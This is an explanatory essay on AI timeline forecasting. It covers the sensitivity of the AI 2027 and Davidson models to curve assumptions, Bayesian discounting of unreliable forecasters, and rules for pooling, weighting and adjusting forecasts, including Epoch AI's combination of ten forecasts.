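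The aggressive scenario, in which models of 2025 could automate more than a third of research tasks, did not happen. The central scenario has been more accurate so far. It predicted that AI would be able to automate at least 20% of research by the end of 2026, and Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. The two figures measure different things, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

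### The curve in the AI 2027 model

Sometimes the assumption that most affects the date is the shape of a curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2025) examined the program behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The program forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extrapolated it to the length a superhuman coder would need.

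In 40 to 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length and whatever length a superhuman coder needs. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic put the required length at six weeks of work and Eli Lifland at ten years. The table shows how little this difference moves the date on the accelerating curve, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

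| Starting horizon | Target | Wait if doublings take equally long | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks of work | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the actual program with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The accelerating simulations made up almost half the total and mostly finished first, so they largely determined the early half of the forecast.

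The input that did matter was the 10% reduction per doubling, which the original program treated as a fixed value. For the ten-year target, a 5% reduction gives a wait of 51 months, and a 20% reduction gives 22 months. The historical data could not determine the right percentage. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. Six curves with plausible arguments behind them put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

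In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) reject the nanosecond test. They think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so the doubling time depends on the horizon rather than the date. A lower starting horizon therefore needs a longer first doubling time, which should shrink to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

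Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that changing one input alone is misleading when two inputs belong together, but their reply does not make the early dates any firmer. Once a forecaster accepts the accelerating curve, the date when it reaches infinity depends entirely on the present doubling time and how quickly doublings shorten. They admit that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and they support the acceleration mainly with a conceptual argument that long tasks share the same planning skills. In December 2025, Lifland preferred to assume that each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, rather than 10%. That small change moves the date when the curve reaches infinity from 45 months away to 56.

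Titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it calculated the growing speed-up from AI incorrectly. The model implied that AI progress had been about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3 to 30%. Halfway between today's multiplier of 1.1 and a superhuman coder's 8.5, the program used their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant it to take the geometric mean of the amounts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and then add 1, which gives only 1.87.

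Correcting that mistake delayed the median by nine months. All the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller improvements, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo stress that 30% is still a serious possibility. Even so, a forecast that changed this much after outsiders checked the code was more uncertain than its published distribution showed.

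### Assumptions built into the equations

A sensitivity analysis can vary only the assumptions that the modeller made adjustable. A critic of Davidson's model found that making the hardest tasks harder to automate, while leaving the requirement for automating 20% of tasks unchanged, made the easiest tasks easier to automate. This surprising result came from the model's equations rather than from any number a user would normally question.

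The program calculates every level of automation from two inputs. T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and G is how many times more that is than the amount needed for 20%. The levels that matter here are

- 20% automation: T / G
- 5% automation: T / G^(9.5/7)

With Davidson's settings, T is 10^36 and G is 10^4, so 20% automation takes 10^32 FLOP and 5% takes about 4 × 10^30. If a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute and raises T to 10^39 and G to 10^7, the 20% level stays at 10^32, but the 5% level falls to about 3 × 10^29, less than a tenth of its earlier value.

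This matters because, in the model, investors start spending heavily on AI once it can automate 6% of tasks. With the new inputs, the investment boom arrives about two and a half years earlier, even though those inputs add no information about easy tasks. The effect disappeared when the critic rewrote the program to make the lower levels fixed fractions of the 20% level.

The critic's version is not obviously more realistic. If tasks are spread widely above the 20% level, they may also be spread widely below it, as Davidson's equations assume. But the choice affects the forecast. If a clever method let AI go from 20% to 100% automation with almost no extra compute, full automation would come just over a year earlier in Davidson's version and 3.4 years earlier in the critic's.

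The same critic disputes Davidson's conclusion that a slower transition from 20% to full automation means an earlier AGI date if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. This follows if only G changes, but in reality whatever slows the transition could also affect other inputs. For example, if obstacles in the workplace make AI harder to use, it may also be harder to substitute AI for human researchers. When the critic changed G and the substitution setting together and removed the option to trade training compute for running compute, AGI arrived later in the model.

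Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that transformative AI could arrive much earlier or later than Cotra's model implies, for reasons the model essentially does not include. Developers might be unable to get training data for some crucial tasks, or a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience might make most of the trial and error unnecessary. Changing the assumed growth of compute does not account for either case, so a forecaster has to compare the model with others built differently or assign such cases a probability by judgment.

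### What to do with a decisive input

Once forecasters know which input matters most, the quickest way to improve the forecast is to give that input a realistic range. For example, Cotra could have allowed for algorithms improving threefold a year. In the simple formula, closing a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which is near the low end for a brain-sized network, takes 14.4 years at her growth rate but 8.7 years with the faster algorithms. Counting from 2020, her forecast would then have shown 2029 as a possible date instead of 2034. The early part of her distribution, which people preparing for AI needed most, would have changed more than the median.

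Choosing the range is still a matter of judgment. Hobbhahn adjusted his forecast by hand to add the missing uncertainty about wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unforeseen events. This mostly delayed the forecast, moving his 10th percentile from about 2025 to 2028 and his 75th from 2052 to 2058. By December 2023, he thought even his aggressive version put the date too late, and his own median was 2030 or earlier.

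Better measurement is the more lasting remedy when it is possible. Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, although correcting her estimate of it would have moved her date by more than eight years. Later research corrected her central value but left a wide range, because efficiency depends heavily on the task and on which models researchers compare.

If neither remedy is enough, a forecaster can publish a separate date for each value of the decisive input. Combining the two curves in the *AI 2027* model produces a median that may describe neither. For Lifland's ten-year target, the separate waits in the simplified calculation are 37 and 73 months. Separate dates show readers that the disagreement is about whether doublings get easier, so they can watch for evidence on that point.

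Early data can barely distinguish steady doubling from accelerating doubling. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, steady doubling gives about 95 minutes a year later, and accelerating doubling gives about 115. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well above both, which suggests that the assumed first doubling time was too long but is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. The gap is large by October 2027, after 30 months, when steady doubling gives about 25 hours and accelerating doubling gives about 340. If the accelerating curve is right, a superhuman coder with a ten-year horizon is then only seven months away.

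## Combining sources of differing reliability

With a separate date for each assumption, readers still have several forecasts that deserve different amounts of trust. To get one probability, they have to decide how much to trust each source and choose a rule for combining the forecasts.

### Discounting a single source

Bayes' rule works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

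Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to an Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2028, and then an analyst predicts that one will. A reliable analyst would make this prediction with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the reader's odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and the probability rises to 50%.

The reader may not know whether the analyst is reliable. Let r be the chance that the analyst's predictions track the truth. If they don't, the analyst makes this prediction with probability a whether or not it is true. With p and q for the reliable analyst's 0.8 and 0.2, the likelihood ratio becomes

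(r × p + (1 − r) × a) / (r × q + (1 − r) × a)

With r and a both at 0.5, this is 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. The analyst's prediction now raises the reader's probability from 20% to only 32%.

| Chance that the analyst is reliable | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |

The formula comes from the philosophers of science Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They imagined a scientist who doesn't know whether a measuring instrument works perfectly or gives random readings. In their example, the scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and tests a consequence that has probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A positive reading from a perfect instrument would raise the hypothesis's probability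 to 3/4. If there is an even chance that the instrument gives random readings, the same reading raises it to only 5/8.

Doubt about the source also limits what a very confident forecast can do. Even if a reliable analyst were never wrong, the likelihood ratio could not exceed

1 + r / ((1 − r) × a)

With r and a at 0.5, the limit is 3, so an analyst who may well be guessing can at most triple the reader's odds, however certain the prediction sounds. Better evidence that the analyst is reliable would raise the limit.

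The value of a depends on the source's habits and interests. If the head of an AI company would very probably predict early AGI whatever the truth, a might be 0.9. With r still at 0.5, the ratio then falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. If a well-known sceptic makes the same prediction, a might be 0.1, and the ratio rises to 3.

More positive reports from one source can even weaken the case for a hypothesis. Suppose that 40% of new models are real breakthroughs if AGI is near, and 10% if it isn't. There is a 50% chance that a commentator can recognise breakthroughs. If not, the commentator praises 90% of new models at random. When the commentator calls one model a breakthrough, the odds that AGI is near rise by a factor of 1.3. After the same verdict on a second model, the combined factor is only 1.18, because the commentator is now more likely to be praising models at random. Bovens and Hartmann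 found this effect when a source is unlikely to be reliable, gives positive reports easily and is reporting on weak tests.

One remedy is to check the source against known answers. Archaeologists can test a dating method on objects with the date carved into them. If a useless method would be right half the time, two correct results raise r from 0.5 to 0.8. Forecasters can do the same with questions that have already resolved, but correct answers raise r only for similar questions. We learned little about the AI Digest respondents' AGI dates from their accuracy on benchmark questions.

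### Rules for combining several forecasts

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. If one forecaster gives 10% and another 1%, equal weights give 5.5%. This rule is right when exactly one source is correct and each source's weight is the probability that it is the correct one.

The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

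Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the forecasters' odds, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Forecasts of 10% and 1% have odds of 1/9 and 1/99. With equal weights, the pooled odds are about 1/30, and the pooled probability is 3.2%.

This rule suits forecasters who have each considered everything they know, so that every forecast contains some information. Under this rule, new evidence that doubles every forecaster's odds also doubles the pooled odds, whereas in a linear pool of 10% and 50% with fixed weights, it raises the pooled odds by a factor of only 1.7. Pooling by odds has also done better than averaging probabilities in large comparisons on questions that later resolved.

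When forecasts are pooled by odds, one extreme forecast can almost override the others. Suppose one model gives transformative AI a 60% chance by some date and another gives it one in a million. The linear pool gives 30%, while pooling by odds gives about 0.1%. If the one-in-a-million model might be wrong, 0.1% is far too low. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the linear pool when someone has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust.

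Some forecasters "extremize" the pooled result, moving it further from 50% by multiplying the logarithm of its odds by a factor above 1. If three people each give 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. A factor of 1.73, which one theoretical analysis recommends, turns 70% into 81%. The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues found that factors from about 1.2 to 3.9 worked best in practice. If all three people relied on the same chart, however, the pooled forecast should stay at 70%.

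Extremizing a timeline forecast leaves the median unchanged, since odds of 1 stay at 1, but narrows the spread on both sides. A forecast of 25% by 2030 and 88% by 2100, for example, becomes 13% and 97%. That extra confidence is hard to justify when everyone reads the same few sources.

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool whose weights change as data arrive. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two models start with equal weights and assigned the outcome probabilities of 30% and 10%, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After ten such observations, the ratio of their weights is 59,049 to 1.

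That calculation assumes one of the models is true. If all of them are false, it still puts nearly all the weight on whichever fits best. It also requires models that make predictions about the same observations, and most timeline models don't. For example, Davidson's calendar-year model doesn't assign probabilities to benchmark scores.

### Weights from calibration questions

Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method in the 1980s for weighting experts by their measured performance. Experts answer calibration questions from their own field, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them later. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95th.

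An expert's accuracy score is the probability, from a statistical test, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, and weights each expert in proportion to the product.

Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the range, five fall in its lower part, four in its upper part, and none above it, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.68. For the second, who is overconfident, three true answers fall below the range, two in each part of it, and three above it, which gives a score of about 0.002. The overconfident expert gets almost no weight, because somewhat narrower ranges can't make up for a more than 300-fold difference in accuracy scores.

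*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies that used the method since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the usual 5% test of calibration. Within a study, the best expert's accuracy score was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. But most studies had at least one expert who passed, so the weights can help.

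To test the weights fairly, the researchers set them using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. It beat an equal-weighted combination in 42 of the 49 studies. Its average statistical accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but its narrower ranges more than made up for that.

Researchers also tested whether differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill didn't matter.

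The weights given to individual experts are less dependable than the method of weighting experts by performance. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one split of the questions, and for seven of those eight the weight swung between 0 and 1 depending on which questions the researchers used. Cooke and colleagues therefore claim to have validated performance weighting in general, but not any particular set of weights.

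Suitable questions are hard to find for AI timelines. Benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue all depend on the overall pace of AI, but the accuracy test treats each question as a separate trial. For 2025, the test would have given nearly all the weight to people who extrapolated the fast trend, even if that had been a lucky guess. A better set would also include questions whose answers don't depend on that pace, such as how long new data centres take to build.

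### Epoch AI's pool of ten forecasts

Epoch AI's 2023 review shows how much the choice of weights and rules can matter. It published the weights that eight staff members gave to five models and five judgments. The staff weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment by how likely the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this question. The table covers the five models.

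| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Phase changes in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Number of insights needed | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

The brain emulation model estimates when people could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. This requires fast enough hardware, a project that can pay for it, good enough scanning and enough neuroscience, and the model's date is when the last of these arrives. The staff gave the model little weight because current AI progress has so little to do with copying brains.

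The weighted average of the probabilities for 2050, called the linear pool, is 29%. Pooling the same probabilities by odds gives 24%. Epoch also used the linear pool but published 27%, because it fitted a smooth curve to each model's known dates and then averaged the curves.

Fitting curves to the forecasts introduces error. Epoch's average for 2030 is 8%, equal to the highest of the five models' own figures for that year, while the weighted average of those figures is about 6%. At least one curve must therefore be well above the forecast it represents. A curve fitted to Karnofsky's judgment gives a 24% chance of arrival by 2030, although he forecast only "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. Epoch had left out the 2036 figure and warned that the curve would miss important parts of his view.

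Epoch's pooled median for the models is 2089. That date is sensitive to small errors because the pooled probability rises only from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, or about half a percentage point a year. An error of three percentage points would move the median by five or six years.

The five judgments give a much earlier median, 2045. Samotsvety had the largest weight, 0.40, followed by Metaculus with 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast with 0.17, Karnofsky's with 0.12 and the 2022 AI Impacts survey with 0.08. Epoch pooled the judgments by odds, which gives a 57% probability by 2050.

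Epoch used different rules for the two groups because it saw them as different kinds of evidence. Each model starts from its own assumptions, so Epoch treated the models as rival possibilities and each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions hold. The judgments already reflect many considerations, so Epoch combined them with the rule that forecasting research favours for pooling people's information.

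The case for the linear pool is weaker than it looks because more than one of the five models can be right. Davidson's base rates can be a sensible starting point while Cotra's account of compute is also roughly right. A Bayesian would start from the base rates and update on the evidence about compute, instead of giving each a share of the probability. The weights also add up to 1, so the pool assigns no probability to all five models being badly wrong.

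The staff's disagreement about weights made a large difference for the models. Applying each person's weights to the models' 2050 figures gives results from 16%, for someone who put 0.14 on biological anchors, to 41%, for someone who put 0.83 on them. The same calculation for the judgments gives 54% to 59%. The staff disagreed about those weights too, giving Cotra's personal forecast between 0.05 and 0.47, but the forecasts were so similar that the choice of weights made little difference.

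The absence of transformative AI since 2023 barely changes the weights, since every model assigned a low probability to arrival by 2026. The continued improvement of AI with more compute is better evidence for Cotra's approach, though readers have to guess how strong it is. If that improvement is three times as probable under her assumptions as under the others, her weight rises from 0.50 to 0.75, Davidson's falls to 0.14, and the linear pool for 2050 rises from 29% to 38%.

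Correcting the model changes the forecast more than changing its weight does. Even if the 2020 version got all the weight, the pooled probability would be only 47% by 2050. If a version with Alexander's faster growth rates gave 80%, the pooled probability would be 45% with the staff's original weights and 63% with the new ones.

Reweighting the judgment-based forecasts makes even less difference. Dropping the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's forecast, which had the latest median dates, raises the pooled probability for 2050 only from 57% to 61%. Replacing old forecasts with newer ones from the same sources is more useful, since the AI Impacts median alone is now 17 years earlier.

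### Forecasts that share their evidence

Epoch's two tables overlap, so it would be a mistake to average them as if they were separate evidence. Cotra's personal forecast uses an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models, so an average would count biological anchors once as a model and again through both forecasts. Epoch also found that staff who gave more weight to Cotra's model tended to give more weight to her personal forecast.

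Newer forecasts overlap at least as much.

| Shared input | Forecasts that use it |
|---|---|
| Compute requirement based on the brain | Cotra's model and personal forecast, Hobbhahn's rerun, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE |
| Epoch AI's data on compute, algorithms or revenue | Alexander's correction of Cotra, Crox's rerun of Davidson, the AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation |
| METR's time horizons | METR's own extrapolation, the AI Futures Model, *The Customer Is the Builder* |
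| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* |

Suppose five forecasters each predict AGI by 2035, and any one prediction alone would double a reader's odds. A reader who starts at 20% and treats the predictions as independent doubles the odds five times and reaches 89%. If all five forecasters simply extended METR's chart, their predictions amount to one piece of evidence, and the reader should double the odds only once, to reach 33%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five predictions are worth about 1.7 independent ones, which gives 44%.

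Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied dependent sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of such sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their combined precision tend to be remarkably low.

For example, suppose each forecaster's median date has a typical error of 10 years. Averaging four independent forecasts cuts the error to 5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four forecasts cuts it only to 8.4 years, and averaging any number of similar forecasts can't bring it below 7.7. Adding an independent forecast with a typical error of 12 years to the four correlated ones cuts it to 6.9. A less accurate source that uses different evidence can therefore reduce the error more than any number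 of more accurate sources that share the evidence the reader already has.

Bovens and Hartmann found a case that seems to contradict this, in which two positive readings from one instrument are stronger evidence than one each from two independent instruments. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise gives random readings that are positive 20% of the time. Two positive readings from one instrument then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 7.3, while one each from two instruments multiplies them by 5.1. An instrument that gives random readings would rarely produce two positives, so getting two suggests that the instrument works.

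Timeline evidence seldom offers this benefit, because its errors are mostly systematic. If METR's tasks overstate AI's ability at real work, they will probably still overstate it next month. In the same example, an instrument that repeated its first error every time would give a factor of only 2.25, however often the scientist used it.

The correlations are hard to estimate because there are no resolved AGI forecasts to measure them from. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, called for either training experts to form more independent opinions or using pooling methods that account for the dependence. A rough way to account for it is to group forecasts by their main source of evidence, pool within each group, and then combine the groups. If four forecasts based on METR's trend give 60%, 65%, 65% and 70%, and one based on base rates gives 10%, averaging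 all five equally gives 54%, while averaging within each group first and then weighting the two groups equally gives about 38%.

That result depends on how one groups the forecasts. Someone who thinks METR's trend is much better evidence than base rates should still give its group more weight for that reason, but a fifth forecast based on the same chart would not increase that weight.

Forecasters who read each other are harder to group. The same few dozen people discuss timelines on the same forums, and someone who changes their forecast after seeing a colleague's may not list it as an input. Asking forecasters for their dates before they see anyone else's would help, but most published forecasts were not collected this way.

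### Adjusting a model by judgment

Few forecasters adopt their model's output unchanged. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He explains in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he was allowing mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data that the model left out.

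His change resembles the discount for an unreliable source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a 60% probability by mid-2032 but has a one-in-four chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 20%. The combined probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, which puts the median at mid-2032. Writing an adjustment this way makes a forecaster state how likely the model is to be badly wrong and what the probability would be if it were.

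Lifland had similarly adjusted the forecast from the group's earlier model, using 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of the model's December 2028. By the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He allowed less for unknown mistakes in the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with his model. He felt that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five, but he suspected that his intuition was wrong and mostly followed the model. As a precaution, he then made the model's dates a year later, moving the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the spread, leaving a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

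By August 2026, mostly because of new data, both men had moved their dates earlier than the ones their models gave in December. Their extra caution had therefore moved their forecasts further from the views they later held. That doesn't make the caution unreasonable, since nobody yet knows when an Automated Coder will arrive, and an allowance for unknown mistakes should sometimes prove unnecessary.

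Karnofsky had already made a general argument for such adjustments in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of a single chain of reasoning and accepting the conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering a question from several perspectives, including expert opinion and the record of similar cases, and limiting the weight given to any uncertain one. A long calculation counts as one perspective and gets no extra weight for producing an extreme result.

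His main worry about long chains is that a single bad step can ruin them. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death, which depends on ten claims, each with a probability of 50 to 80%. At 65% each, the chain has a probability of about 1.3%. If one of the ten really has a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson has overlooked an equally unlikely condition, the result is too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Cotra's 2020 forecast contained a milder error of this kind in its rate of algorithmic progress.

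Karnofsky also saw advantages in explicit chains of reasoning. Readers can see which assumption to attack, and the chains can lead to correct conclusions that conventional opinion would have led people to reject. He admitted that he had at first resisted several ideas because they looked like naive chains of logic, and later came to consider them important. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, and recommended using it to explore a question and using cluster thinking to make the final choice.

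He was writing about choosing between actions, such as which charity to support, and pointed out that cluster thinking often produces a decision without settling any belief. A timeline forecaster has to produce a probability, so the method only partly applies. Its bias toward what seems normal can also cause errors when the world is changing quickly, as Todd found when he forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

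Adjustments by judgment also let forecasters move toward the answer they wanted. Someone embarrassed by a forecast of 2030 can cite unknown mistakes and publish 2035, and nobody else can check whether the adjustment should have been one year or five. Critics can at least find errors in an explicit model, as titotal did in the program behind *AI 2027*.

Karnofsky replies that highly uncertain calculations are open to the same abuse. Forecasters have to guess many of their most important inputs, and "it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes." Someone who wants a forecast of 2035 can lower a growth rate slightly, which will look more scientific than adjusting the result directly. He doubts that trusting one's intuition about each obscure input is better than trusting it about the question as a whole.

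The reply is right that wishful thinking can affect models too, but forecasters still need to explain their adjustments. Lifland published the model's median next to his own, with a list of the adjustments he had considered, so readers can reject his judgment and keep the model's date. They can also check over several years whether his changes help. Forecasters can guard against motivated changes by deciding before they run a model how much to allow for its unknown faults, and by asking whether they would make the same allowance if the date had come out ten years later. Kokotajlo's adjustment is hard to explain as wishful thinking, since it moved his date away from what his intuition favoured.

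Publishing an adjustment also helps readers avoid counting the same caution twice. Lifland's forecast of mid-2032 already allows for the chance that his model is missing something. Someone who wants to allow for that chance by averaging in a base-rate forecast should start from his model's date of late 2030 instead.
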